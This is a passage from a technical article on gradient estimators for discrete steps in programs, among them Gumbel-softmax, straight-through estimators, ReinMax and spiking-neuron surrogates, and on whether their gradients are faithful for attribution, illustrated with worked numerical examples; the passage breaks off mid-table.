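The noise Gₖ has a Gumbel distribution, so this method is called the Gumbel-max trick. The probabilities now enter through an ordinary sum, and the noise doesn't depend on them. The only remaining discrete step is the argmax.

Gumbel-softmax replaces that argmax with a softmax:

Xₖ = e^((log αₖ + Gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^((log αⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Softmax preserves order, so at any temperature the largest Xₖ belongs to the option that the hard draw would choose. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) points out that exact ties have probability zero because the noise is continuous. The soft draw therefore approaches the hard one as the temperature falls to zero.

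With two options, only the difference between the two noisy scores matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, which a program can generate as log(u/(1 − u)) from a single uniform number u. With s as the difference between the two log weights, the soft switch is

b̃ = sigmoid((s + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ)

This replaces the hard threshold in the running example's switch with a soft one. When u is 0.5, the noise is zero and s is −1.386. At a temperature of 1, the soft switch b̃ is 0.2 and the gradient of (b̃ − 0.45)² with respect to s is −0.08. At a temperature of 0.1, the switch is about 0.000001 and the gradient is −0.000009.

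### What the temperature does to the gradient

A single draw says little, because soft sampling aims at the average. In the running example, the correct average-output derivative is +0.016 and the average output of the hard program is 0.2225. Integrating over all the possible values of u gives:

| Temperature | Average soft output | Average gradient | Variance of the gradient from one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
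| 1 | 0.093 | −0.023 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.147 | −0.019 | 0.0093 |
| 0.1 | 0.207 | +0.0066 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 0.221 | +0.0150 | 0.56 |

The average gradient has the wrong sign until the temperature falls below about 0.17. At 0.1, the soft output is only 7% too low, but the average gradient is still less than half the correct value. At 0.01, the average gradient is nearly right, but the gradient's variance is ten times larger than at 0.1.

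These rates hold more generally. *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators* (Shekhovtsov, 2021) proves that the bias of Gumbel-softmax for a two-way switch shrinks in proportion to the temperature, while the variance grows in proportion to one over the temperature. If the output is linear in the switch, the bias shrinks with the square of the temperature. The linear function 0.2025 + 0.10b, which gives the same outputs as the running example at b = 0 and b = 1, has an average gradient of 0.0138 even at a temperature of 1.

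The variance grows as the temperature falls because fewer draws contribute almost all of the gradient. A draw has a sizeable gradient only if the noise puts the switch within a few temperatures of its threshold. Cutting the temperature to a tenth makes such draws ten times rarer and their gradients ten times larger, so the average hardly changes, but the variance, which depends on squared size, goes up tenfold. At a temperature of 0.01, about 96% of draws in the running example have a gradient smaller than 0.001 in size, and the remaining gradients range from −8 to +11. Getting a standard error of 10% of the correct answer would take about 218,000 draws, whereas running the hard program twice, once with the switch off and once with it on, is enough to compute that answer exactly.

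The rare large gradients estimate the boundary term from the previous section. They come from runs that a small change in s could switch from off to on. A deterministic relaxation has no such runs. If we smooth the threshold as sigmoid(s/τ) and add no noise, s stays at −1.386 and every run gives the same gradient, which is −0.08 at a temperature of 1 and −0.000009 at 0.1. The gradient approaches zero as the temperature falls further. Soft sampling can approach a useful value at low temperatures because the original program contains randomness to average over.

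With either method, a high temperature gives a strong, steady gradient, but for a program that behaves differently from the original. A low temperature keeps the program close to the original, but the gradient is nearly zero for a deterministic relaxation and very noisy for soft sampling. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the gradient estimate from soft sampling is unbiased for the average output of the soft program but biased for that of the discrete one. Averaging more draws therefore removes the noise but not the bias.

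Both problems get worse when discrete steps follow one another. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the switches, so a run contributes to the gradient only if every switch in the chain is near its threshold. Shekhovtsov shows that with L layers of switches, the chance of a gradient above a given size falls as τ to the power L. In the running example, a switch has a roughly 4% chance of passing a noticeable gradient. With three such switches in a row, all three do so in about one run in 20,000.

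High temperatures can instead make the gradient estimates consistent but biased. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues compared estimates with the exact gradient in a simulation that runs over many time steps, using a version that keeps the hard draw in the forward pass. At a temperature of 0.1, the average estimate stayed close to the exact gradient throughout. At 1.0, the estimates varied little, but their average moved further from the exact gradient with every time step. Checking only whether repeated runs agree would therefore favor the less accurate setting.

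Soft values also affect parts of the program that were already differentiable. Everything after a soft switch receives a number such as 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. Shekhovtsov points out that this biases the gradients of ordinary parameters downstream, which would be unbiased with a hard draw.

### Going back to the hard operation

Differentiable logic-gate networks show how much a soft model can differ from its hard version. Each unit takes two inputs. During training, it computes a softmax-weighted average of all 16 possible logic functions of two bits, such as "and" and "or". After training, it computes only the function with the largest weight.

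In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found that switching from the soft network to the hard one could lower accuracy by 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This gap was larger in deeper networks. In the trained soft network, 49.8% of the units had not converged on a single function. Adding Gumbel noise and choosing a single gate in the forward pass reduced the gap by 98%.

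Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, separated the effect of the noise from the effect of choosing a single gate. Kim used images of handwritten digits in pure black and white, so that hard and soft versions of each gate agree on the inputs and only the blending can cause a gap. At a temperature of 2, the gap between the blended network and the same network with one gate per unit reached 24 percentage points during training, or 40 with Gumbel noise added to the blend. By the end of training, these gaps had fallen to 0.6 and 2.1 points. At a temperature of 0.1, the blend without noise had no measurable gap, and the noisy one peaked at 2 points. The noise widened the gap, so the improvement that Yousefi and colleagues found must have come mainly from running hard gates during training. According to Kim, the gap arises because a blend lets a unit produce an in-between output that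 suits the training data but that no single gate produces.

The gate with the largest weight may not be the one a unit most resembles. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example with a weight of 0.4 on "return A", 0.3 on "return B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the blend returns 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounded, these outputs match "A or B" on all four inputs. But the conversion keeps "return A" because it has the largest weight, so the unit then returns 0 instead of 1 for (0,1).

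Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that this problem can persist even when every unit puts nearly all its weight on one option. Suppose a network has 1,000 switches, each 1% on, and its output depends on how many are on. The soft total is 10, which may be exactly the best value for the task. The hard version turns every switch off, so its total is 0. Adding more switches and moving each one proportionally closer to off leaves the error just as large.

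Gerlach also tested whether gradients can predict the effect of committing a unit to one gate. The prediction multiplies the gradient at the unit's output by the difference between the gate's output and the blend's. Gerlach then fixed that gate, left the rest of the network soft and measured the change in the loss. For the gate with the largest weight, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was between 0.58 and 0.99, depending on the layer and the network. For the gate ranked best by the gradient, it was between −0.63 and 0.45. The median squared change in the unit's output was 0.000003 for the gate with the largest weight and 0.42 for the gate ranked best by the gradient. An attribution has to predict the effect of the larger kind of change, because a flip moves the output all the way from 0 to 1 or back. The experiment was also an easy case for the gradient, since everything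 downstream was still soft.

### Choosing a relaxation and a temperature

If a choice has only a few options, it is better to sum over them than to use a relaxation. Maddison and colleagues, who helped introduce Gumbel-softmax, say that summing is always preferable when the computation is feasible. With many options or many switches, the best method depends on the target. Soft sampling suits a program that already makes random draws, when the question is about the average output. A deterministic relaxation suits a rounded or thresholded quantity whose in-between values mean something. For a ranking, the method must also return what the attribution needs. Tracing an output back to particular items requires the grid of fractions, because soft ranks alone are not enough.

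The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the inputs. In the courier example, a temperature of 0.1 blurs the boundary over a few hundred grams, but if the program measured weight in grams, the same temperature would blur it over a fraction of a gram. For sorting by optimal transport, Paulus and colleagues first standardise the inputs so that the temperature has the same effect on any list. For a threshold, it helps to start by dividing the distance between a typical input and the switching point by the temperature. If the result is above about five, a deterministic relaxation passes almost no gradient.

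Advice on temperature from the training literature carries over poorly to attribution. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero, and they report that many schedules work. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses the same approach to explain a classifier, searching for a changed version of a record for which the classifier would give a different result. That search takes many steps, but an attribution often comes from a single backward pass, which leaves no steps over which to lower the temperature. Training also works across a wide range of temperatures. In the logic-gate networks with hard forward passes, Yousefi and colleagues found final accuracies between 56% and 58% at every temperature they tried from 0.05 to 1. Over the same range, the average gradient in the running example changes sign,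 from +0.011 to −0.023.

Computing an attribution at several temperatures is therefore a useful check. A score that changes sign between temperatures is unreliable, but scores that agree can also be wrong, as they are at temperatures 0.5 and 1 in the running example. Comparing the soft output with the hard one can reveal the problem. The soft output averages 0.147 at temperature 0.5 and 0.093 at temperature 1, instead of 0.2225, which shows that the gradient belongs to a different program. Many internal values near the middle of their range also suggest that the temperature is too high.

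Shekhovtsov's result on bias also allows a correction for soft sampling. If the bias is proportional to the temperature, doubling the estimate at half the temperature and subtracting the estimate at the full temperature cancels most of it. In the running example, the averages at 0.05 and 0.1 are 0.0112 and 0.0066, and the correction gives 0.0159. This works only when both temperatures are low and there are enough draws to measure both averages well.

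When the temperature is too low, most of the gradients are close to zero and a few very large ones determine the average. Computing the attribution separately from each half of the draws usually reveals this, because the two results differ. But if nearly all of the draws miss the threshold, both results can be zero, and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

Good results at a very low temperature also deserve suspicion. BayesBiNN trained networks with binary weights using Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 10⁻¹⁰, and it worked well even though the variance should have made learning practically impossible. Shekhovtsov traced this success to a hidden implementation issue that had in effect turned the method into a deterministic straight-through estimator.

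## Keeping the discrete result and using a substitute derivative

A relaxation changes the program's output. The straight-through estimator avoids this by computing the hard value in the forward pass and using the derivative of a smooth function only in the backward pass. The output then matches the discrete program's exactly, but the gradient can still be far too large or have the wrong sign.

### One line of code

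The usual implementation is

result = soft + stop_gradient(hard − soft)

where hard is the discrete value and soft is the value of the smooth function. The function stop_gradient returns its argument unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass, the two copies of soft cancel and leave hard. In the backward pass, the part in brackets contributes nothing, so the derivative is that of soft. If the switch in the running example is off and soft is p = 0.2, the line computes 0.2 + (0 − 0.2) = 0, and its derivative with respect to s is p(1 − p) = 0.16. Paulus and colleagues provide a wrapper that does this to any soft function in their libraries.

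The cancellation works whatever `soft` is. Replacing `soft` with `1,000 × soft` or `−soft` leaves the output unchanged but multiplies the gradient by 1,000 or flips its sign. An exact forward pass is therefore no evidence that the backward pass is right. It also removes the gap between soft and hard outputs, which can otherwise expose a bad relaxation.

### A slope in place of a difference

The output in the running example is f(b) = (b − 0.45)², which has a slope of −0.9 at b = 0 and 1.1 at b = 1. The estimator multiplies the slope at the drawn setting by 0.16. A draw of 0 gives −0.9 × 0.16 = −0.144, and a draw of 1 gives 1.1 × 0.16 = +0.176. Since 80% of draws are 0, the average is

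0.8 × (−0.144) + 0.2 × 0.176 = −0.08

The correct average-output derivative is +0.016. More draws only pin down the −0.08 more precisely.

Writing the two calculations side by side shows where the error comes from:

correct derivative = [f(1) − f(0)] × p(1 − p)

straight-through estimate = f′(b) × p(1 − p)

The estimator replaces the difference between the two outputs with the slope of f at the sampled setting. Extending a straight line with that slope to the other setting gives a change of −0.9 or +1.1, instead of the real +0.10. The replacement is sure to be exact only if f is a straight line. For this curve, the two errors also cancel on average when p is exactly 0.5, but not at any other probability.

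The average of −0.08 equals the soft-program derivative from earlier because the function is a square. A square's slope changes linearly, so the average of the slopes equals the slope at the average setting. With most other functions, the two numbers differ.

The same replacement happens with more than two options. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, write the exact gradient as a sum over pairs of options:

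Σᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ · [f(i) − f(j)] · ∂πᵢ/∂θ

Here πⱼ is the probability of option j and θ is one of the scores that set the probabilities. They prove that the straight-through estimate is, on average, this same sum with the bracket replaced by the slope at j times the step from j to i. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) calls this an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the gradient. "Unbiased" refers to the approximation, which can itself have the wrong sign.

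With several switches, the condition for getting the right average is slightly looser than linearity. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020) show in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* that the estimator is unbiased if the output is multilinear, meaning that different switches may multiply each other but no switch multiplies itself. For example, if the output is b₁b₂, its slope with respect to b₁ is b₂, which is exactly the effect of flipping b₁ while b₂ stays fixed.

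Their counterexample is a switch x that is either −1 or 1, with output x². The output is always 1, so the switch has no effect and the true gradient is zero. But the slope 2x isn't zero at either setting. Under the same sigmoid as before, the average straight-through gradient is −0.384 if x is 1 with probability 0.2, and +0.384 if that probability is 0.8. An attribution would therefore show a switch with no effect lowering the output in the first case and raising it in the second.

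Replacing x² with 1 in the formula fixes this, and Shekhovtsov and Yanush point out that every function of two-way switches has such a multilinear form. In the squared error that Yin and colleagues analysed, they replace each switch's squared term with the constant it always equals. This leaves the discrete program unchanged and makes the straight-through gradient unbiased. In the running example, the multilinear form is 0.2025 + 0.10b, and every draw then gives 0.016. Using the multilinear form is worthwhile whenever the computation after the switches can be written out. With a deep network after the switches, that would mean listing a term for every combination of them, which is rarely possible.

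The bias is smaller when each switch contributes only a little to what follows. Shekhovtsov and Yanush consider units that sum n switches with random weights of a standard overall size. As n grows, flipping any one switch changes the slopes less, in proportion to 1/√n, so a local slope better approximates the effect of a full flip. They claim this only for a network at the start of training. Training can give a few switches large weights, and attributions often concern those switches.

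### Choosing the slope

The 0.16 in the running example is the slope of the sigmoid. The identity version of the estimator uses a slope of 1 instead, and the clipped identity uses 1 if the input to the threshold is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) traces the clipped version to 2016 work by Hubara and colleagues. By 2020, the clipped version had become the standard choice for binary networks.

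| Version | Slope at s = −1.386 | Draw of 0 | Draw of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| Clipped identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid slope | 0.16 | −0.144 | +0.176 | −0.08 |

None of these versions can give the correct +0.016. The average of f′(b) over the draws is −0.5, and each version multiplies it by a number that is positive or zero.

The correct slope depends on the noise in the program. If the program adds random noise to the input of a threshold, the correct slope is the rate at which the probability of switching on rises with the input. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that logistic noise leads to the sigmoid slope and that uniform noise between −1 and 1 leads to the clipped identity. According to them, Hinton originally proposed sampling at random in the forward pass and using the slope of the noise distribution in the backward pass. They say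 that most people cite the 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which gives the identity version and wrongly attributes it to Hinton.

A plain threshold has no noise to determine its slope, so the slope is a free choice. The tests "x > 0" and "10x > 0" always give the same result, but with the identity slope, the gradient with respect to x is ten times larger for the second. The choice of slope often matters little for training, as *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) argues, but it sets the size of the score in an attribution.

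Even a missing constant factor can distort an attribution if the program has several layers. A switch with settings −1 and 1 moves by 2 when it flips, so its slope needs a factor of 2 that a switch with settings 0 and 1 doesn't. Shekhovtsov and Yanush found a published method that omitted this factor, and it trained substantially worse in their comparison. The error multiplies across layers, so in a ten-layer program the gradient is 1,024 times too small for the first layer but only 2 times too small for the last. Someone ranking the layers by gradient would wrongly conclude that the early ones hardly matter.

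Many versions also have a temperature. In *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that the common softmax version uses one temperature for two unrelated jobs. It controls how random the draw is in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, how widely the gradient spreads over the options that weren't drawn. They use a separate temperature for each. For a network with two layers of 200 binary units, trained to classify small pictures of clothing, the best pair was 0.1 forward and 0.7 backward. In a second test, a network compressed handwritten digits into four codes with eight possible values each. With separate temperatures it used nearly all eight values, while the older methods left many unused.

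For an attribution, the forward temperature isn't free to vary, because it belongs to the program under study. Making the draws less random would explain a different program. The backward temperature doesn't affect the output at all, so nothing in the program determines it. In the table lookup from the previous section, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 select from the entries 50, 20 and 10. With an ordinary argmax in the forward pass, the program returns 10, and the gradients for the three scores are:

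| Backward temperature | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.76 | −2.11 |
| 1 | 6.36 | −0.70 | −5.66 |

The first score goes from least important to most important, and the second changes sign. The true effects of choosing the first and second are +40 and +10. Shah and colleagues chose their temperatures by a grid search for the lowest loss on held-out data. That is sensible for training, but it gives no reason to trust one row of this table over the other.

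### Weighting the slope by the draw

A fixed slope fails in the running example because draws of 0 are four times as common as draws of 1, so the slope of −0.9 dominates the average. An estimator can do better by giving more weight to the rarer draws.

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax does this indirectly. It adds Gumbel noise to the scores, as in soft sampling, and uses the argmax of the noisy scores in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it uses the derivative of the softmax of those same noisy scores. Jang and colleagues proposed it for cases where the program needs a truly discrete value, such as an action in reinforcement learning. In the running example, the average gradients compare with those from ordinary soft sampling as follows:

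| Temperature | Soft sampling | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.023 | −0.050 |
| 0.1 | +0.0066 | +0.0029 |
| 0.01 | +0.0150 | +0.0147 |

The straight-through version corrects the forward pass to give an exact output, but this moves the gradient further from the correct +0.016 at all three temperatures.

Both columns approach +0.016 as the temperature falls. At a low temperature, nearly all of the gradient comes from draws close to the threshold, and about half of those come out as 0 and half as 1, however uneven the split is across all draws. The slopes −0.9 and 1.1 therefore get equal weight, and their average is 0.10, the true difference. The scatter grows as the temperature falls, as it does in soft sampling.

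*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) introduces Gumbel-Rao, which fixes the drawn option and averages the derivative over all the noise that could have led to it. This lowers the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. *Cold Analysis of Rao-Blackwellized Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2023) found that Gumbel-Rao's limit at zero temperature has a simple formula that needs no noise.

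Liu and colleagues derived the same formula another way and called it ReinMax. They replaced the difference f(i) − f(j) with the average of the slopes at both ends instead of the slope at one end. In the running example, the average is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.10, and multiplying by 0.16 gives exactly 0.016.

A single run visits only one end, so the method has to combine the ends across runs. With two options, it multiplies the slope by half the probability of the setting that did not come up. A draw of 0 gives −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, a draw of 1 gives 1.1 × 0.4 = +0.44, and the average is

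0.8 × (−0.09) + 0.2 × 0.44 = +0.016

ReinMax works for any number of options. It evaluates the softmax derivative at the midpoint between the probabilities and the drawn choice, doubles the result and subtracts half of the ordinary straight-through estimate. It takes about as much time and memory as the ordinary estimator. Liu and colleagues compared its direction with that of the exact gradient in a network small enough that they could run all 4,096 combinations of its discrete values. ReinMax was closer to the exact direction than the older methods throughout training.

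ReinMax is correct only on average. Four runs in five still give −0.09, so an attribution computed from one backward pass will usually have the wrong sign. The standard deviation is also larger, at 0.21 against 0.13 for the sigmoid slope, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the correct answer takes about 17,600 draws. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a similar increase in a trained network, where the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the ordinary estimator.

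Wang and Bui also give a simpler explanation of ReinMax. The difference f(1) − f(0) equals the area under the slope of f between 0 and 1. The ordinary estimator approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end, while ReinMax uses a trapezium through the slopes at both ends. Integrated gradients, applied to the switch, computes the whole area. The trapezium gives the exact area when f is quadratic, because the slope is then a straight line, but only approximates it when the slope is curved.

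Changing the exponent in the running example shows this. If the output is |b − 0.45|³, turning the switch on raises it by 0.075, but the average of the two end slopes is 0.15, twice as much. With an exponent of 1.5, the output rises by 0.106 and the average slope is 0.053, half as much. Liu and colleagues trained a set of 128 such switches with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3, and ReinMax came close to the best possible result each time. That task requires only the correct sign, but an attribution comparing a switch with exponent 3 to one with exponent 1.5 would misstate their relative importance by a factor of four.

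Larger errors occur if the switch feeds a steep function. Suppose the output is sigmoid(20(b − 0.5)), which is very close to 0 with the switch off and very close to 1 with it on. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the slopes there average 0.0009, although flipping the switch changes the output by almost 1. If a second hard threshold with no surrogate of its own replaces the sigmoid, both slopes are exactly zero.

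The arbitrariness from the second section also remains in a milder form. Adding a multiple of b(1 − b) to the output doesn't change the discrete program, and it doesn't change ReinMax's estimate either, because the extra slopes at the two ends cancel. But adding −b(1 − b)(1 − 2b), which is also zero at both settings, lowers both end slopes by 1, so the average slope falls from 0.10 to −0.90.

Wang and Bui explain why more accurate rules for computing an area don't help much. Simpson's rule needs the slope halfway between two options, at a value the discrete program never takes. Fitting a cubic curve to the slope needs second derivatives, which take too much computation in a large network. They also tried weighting the two ends unequally, but equal weights worked best.

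Two later variants, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, have less scatter than ReinMax but more bias. They trained better than earlier methods in most of the settings tested. Accepting more bias for less scatter can be worthwhile in training, where each step uses a new, quick estimate. It is usually a poor choice for attribution, because averaging more draws removes the scatter but not the bias.

### The general family

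Researchers derived these estimators separately, from different starting points. *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) instead defines a family of estimators by two conditions. The gradient estimate for the sum of two outputs must equal the sum of their separate estimates, and the estimate must be correct on average when the output is linear in the discrete values.

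This family includes the ordinary straight-through estimator, ReinMax and several older methods. Hooper and Shekhovtsov prove that ReinMax is the same estimator as the zero-temperature limit of Gumbel-Rao. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax fails the second condition at ordinary temperatures because, on a linear output, it gives the same biased estimate as soft sampling.

Within the family, they look for the estimator with the least variance, using a simplified measure that they can minimise exactly. The hard version of this search also requires the estimate to be right on average for every quadratic output. The soft version allows some error on quadratic outputs but adds a penalty of adjustable strength for it.

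A two-way switch is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the estimator multiplies the slope by w₀ after a draw of 0 and by w₁ after a draw of 1. Being right for linear outputs requires

(1 − p)w₀ + p·w₁ = p(1 − p)

The output b² has a slope of 0 at b = 0 and 2 at b = 1, and it rises by 1 when the switch turns on. Being right for this output requires

p · w₁ · 2 = p(1 − p)

The solution is w₁ = (1 − p)/2 and w₀ = p/2, which are ReinMax's weights. For a two-way switch, no other weights satisfy both equations. Without the quadratic requirement, the weights that vary least are w₀ = w₁ = p(1 − p), which give the ordinary straight-through estimator with the sigmoid slope. Weights between these two choices vary less than ReinMax's and give less bias on quadratic outputs than the ordinary estimator's.

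With more options, there is more freedom, and the new estimators can improve on both. Hooper and Shekhovtsov give formulas for whole-number variables and for choices among unordered categories. On synthetic problems, their estimators traded off bias and variance better than existing ones. They also did better at training variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into random codes and then reconstruct it. For attribution, the hard version is more useful because the soft version's penalty is another setting to choose. But neither version removes errors on outputs that curve more sharply than a quadratic, such as the steep sigmoid above.

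### Multiplying two wrapped functions

Programs often contain several straight-through steps, and how a programmer groups them affects the gradient. Paulus and colleagues describe a failure that they believe had not been described before. Suppose a program multiplies max(0, x) by max(0, y), and both x and y are −1. Both factors are 0, so the output is 0. Integrating the soft threshold, as in the previous section, gives a smooth version of max(0, x). At x = −1 and a temperature of 1, its value is 0.313 and its slope is 0.269.

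If the programmer applies the straight-through line to each factor separately, the product rule gives

derivative with respect to x = (soft slope of the x factor) × (hard value of the y factor) = 0.269 × 0 = 0

The derivative with respect to y is zero for the same reason. Each factor has a surrogate slope, but that slope is multiplied by the other factor's hard value, which is zero. Computing the whole product twice, once with hard functions and once with soft ones, and applying the straight-through line once to the result fixes this. The y factor then enters the backward pass at its soft value, and the derivative is 0.269 × 0.313 = 0.084.

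Joint wrapping is clearly an improvement for training, where a zero gradient provides no learning signal, but for attribution zero may be the right answer. Suppose two switches, a and b, are both off and the output is a × b. Turning on a alone leaves the output at 0, so its flip effect is 0, and wrapping each switch separately correctly returns 0. Wrapping the product once returns a positive number. If the switches come on independently at random, and each soft value is the probability that its switch is on, that number is exactly the derivative of the average output. Separate wrapping therefore suits questions about flipping one switch in this run, while joint wrapping suits questions about the average over many runs.

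Joint wrapping also has a limit. If the programmer wraps the entire program in a single straight-through line, the gradient is exactly the derivative of the soft program, and only the output value differs from an ordinary relaxation.

### A gradient that points away from the better choice

Outside the running example, the clearest case of a wrong sign comes from Le and Ngo's work on route-finding. Their program stores the distances from a few landmarks to every place on a map. If l is a landmark, the distance between two places u and t can't be less than the difference between their distances from l. A larger value for this lower bound lets the search ignore more of the map, so the program should choose landmarks that give large bounds.

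Their counterexample uses a plain argmax with no noise. It has two places, u and t, and two possible landmarks, A and B. The roads u–t and t–B have length 2, and the roads t–A and u–B have length 1. From A, the distances to u and t are 3 and 1, a difference of 2. From B, they are 1 and 2, a difference of −1. The absolute differences give bounds of 2 for A and 1 for B, so A is the better choice.

The relaxation puts a weight p on A and 1 − p on B, which makes the soft bound

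|2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|

At p = 0.4, the soft bound is 0.2 and its slope is +3, so raising the weight on A looks like an improvement. The hard program picks B because B has the larger weight. This makes the quantity inside the absolute value −1, where the absolute value has a slope of −1. The backward pass multiplies this slope by 3, the rate at which 3p − 1 changes with p, and returns −3.

The forward pass is exact, since choosing B does give a bound of 1. But the gradient implies that moving towards A would lower the bound, whereas switching to A would actually raise it from 1 to 2. A learner that follows this gradient moves further from A, the better landmark. The soft slope has the right sign, but it is three times as large as the true change of +1. ReinMax's estimate is also wrong. It averages the slopes at the two ends, −3 and +3, and gets 0, so the choice of landmark appears not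 to matter.

Le and Ngo also tested straight-through selection on six road networks and two synthetic ones. In all 19 combinations of network and memory budget, searches using the landmarks it chose examined more places than searches using a simple rule that puts landmarks far apart. The selector can represent the simple rule's choice exactly, so the deficit arises in training. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the estimator from that of other parts of the procedure, such as the random sampling.

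Path methods such as integrated gradients would fail completeness on this counterexample if they used the straight-through derivative, just as they do on an untreated threshold. The derivative is −3 for every p below one half and +3 for every p above it, so the integrated-gradients score from p = 0 to p = 1 would be 0, although the bound rises by 1. Le and Ngo conclude that no continuous function that matches the program at both ends has these derivatives.

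In special cases, the straight-through derivative is the derivative of some function. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies a two-layer network with binary activations and the identity slope. When the network's output is saturated and training starts from zero, each step exactly follows a slope of the loss max(0, −y·uᵀx), where x is the input, y is its correct label (−1 or 1) and u is a single list of weights that summarises the first layer. This loss is continuous, which makes the training easy to analyse, but it differs from the loss the network computes. An attribution based on these derivatives would therefore explain the substitute loss.

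## Why successful training does not prove the gradient faithful

Surrogate gradients train large networks well. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reaches about 70% accuracy on the ImageNet photo benchmark even when each weight can take only four values. This success does not show that the gradient is roughly right or that it can explain the network, because very different backward passes train equally well and give different scores to the same parts of the same network.

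### Different slopes, nearly the same network

When a network has quantized weights, the training program keeps a continuous number for each weight and rounds it in the forward pass. Researchers have proposed many slopes to use for the rounding step in the backward pass, often because they match the staircase shape of the rounding function more closely than the identity does. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* describes 15 examples and proves that, for a large class of these slopes, training proceeds almost exactly as it does with the identity's slope.

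The loss depends only on the rounded weight, so moving the continuous weight has no effect on the loss until it crosses a boundary between two rounded values. Only the timing of these crossings matters. A custom slope makes the continuous weight move faster in some places and slower in others, but the identity slope can produce the same crossing times with a different starting point and learning rate.

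Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 1, and the custom slope is 0.5 in the left half of the interval and 2 in the right half. The loss falls by 1 per unit increase in the rounded weight, and the learning rate is 0.01. A number that starts at 0.5 moves by 0.02 per step and crosses at 1 after 25 steps. With the identity slope, a learning rate of 0.008 and a start at 0.8, the crossing also takes 25 steps. The general rule for the new starting point is

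M(w) = w_b + α ∫ ds/slope(s), integrated from w_b to w

where w_b is a boundary and α, here 0.8, adjusts the learning rate so that M leaves every boundary where it was. The paper compares the two numbers to a person and their reflection in a funhouse mirror, who take steps of different lengths but leave the room at the same moment.

The theorem requires a small learning rate and a slope that is positive, bounded, gradually changing and repeated from one interval to the next. The example breaks the gradual-change condition to keep the arithmetic simple. Many published slopes are zero outside some range, and these behave like a clipped identity instead. With Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, the slope nearly cancels and the starting points need no adjustment.

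The experiments used two-bit weights and a custom slope built from hyperbolic tangents. One network was a small classifier of handwritten digits and the other was ResNet-50. The table gives the share of rounded weights that ended at the same value as in the network trained with the custom slope, using ordinary gradient descent with momentum:

| Compared network | Digits | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
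| Identity slope, adjusted start and learning rate | 98.3% | 68.9% |
| Same custom slope, learning rate raised by 1% | 98.7% | 75.6% |
| Identity slope, no adjustment | 96.5% | 67.5% |

Accuracy on held-out digits was 97.1% with either slope. On ImageNet it was 69.8% with the identity and 68.8% with the custom slope. The ResNet-50 runs are weaker evidence that the weights change in the same way under both slopes, because nearly a third of the weights ended at different values even though the two runs shared their first 10 of 100 epochs. The runs are still good evidence that the slope hardly affects accuracy.

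The choice of surrogate slope does affect the importance scores. Take two weights in the example, one at 0.25 with a loss slope of 1.5 and one at 0.75 with a loss slope of 1. The identity gives them gradients of 1.5 and 1, so the first looks more important. The custom slope gives 0.75 and 2, which reverses the order. We can't tell from training which order is right, because the weights cross the same boundaries at the same times with either surrogate.

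This applies to scores for weights. If a network rounds only its weights, the path from input to output contains no surrogate, so the gradient with respect to the input is exact for the rounded network. Discrete activations do lie on that path, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Spikes and other discrete activations

A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its input, called the potential. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the surrogate slope and the learning rate. The task had 10 classes and 20 input neurons. Each input neuron fired exactly once, so only the timing of the spikes distinguished the classes.

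They compared three slopes, where x is the distance from the threshold and β controls the steepness:

fast sigmoid: 1/(β|x| + 1)²

sigmoid: s(1 − s), with s = sigmoid(βx)

triangle: max(0, 1 − β|x|)

All three reached about the same best accuracy and differed mainly in how wide a range of β worked. A constant slope did only about as well as a network with no hidden layer. A slope whose peak grew with β reduced accuracy to chance when gradients flowed through recurrent connections.

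Now suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons, A and B, with a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1. A has a potential of 0.95 and would raise the output by 1 if it fired. B has a potential of 0.8 and would lower the output by 3. With β = 10, the study's usual setting, the input's score is the slope at A minus three times the slope at B:

| Surrogate | Slope at A | Slope at B | Score of the input |
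|---|---|---|---|
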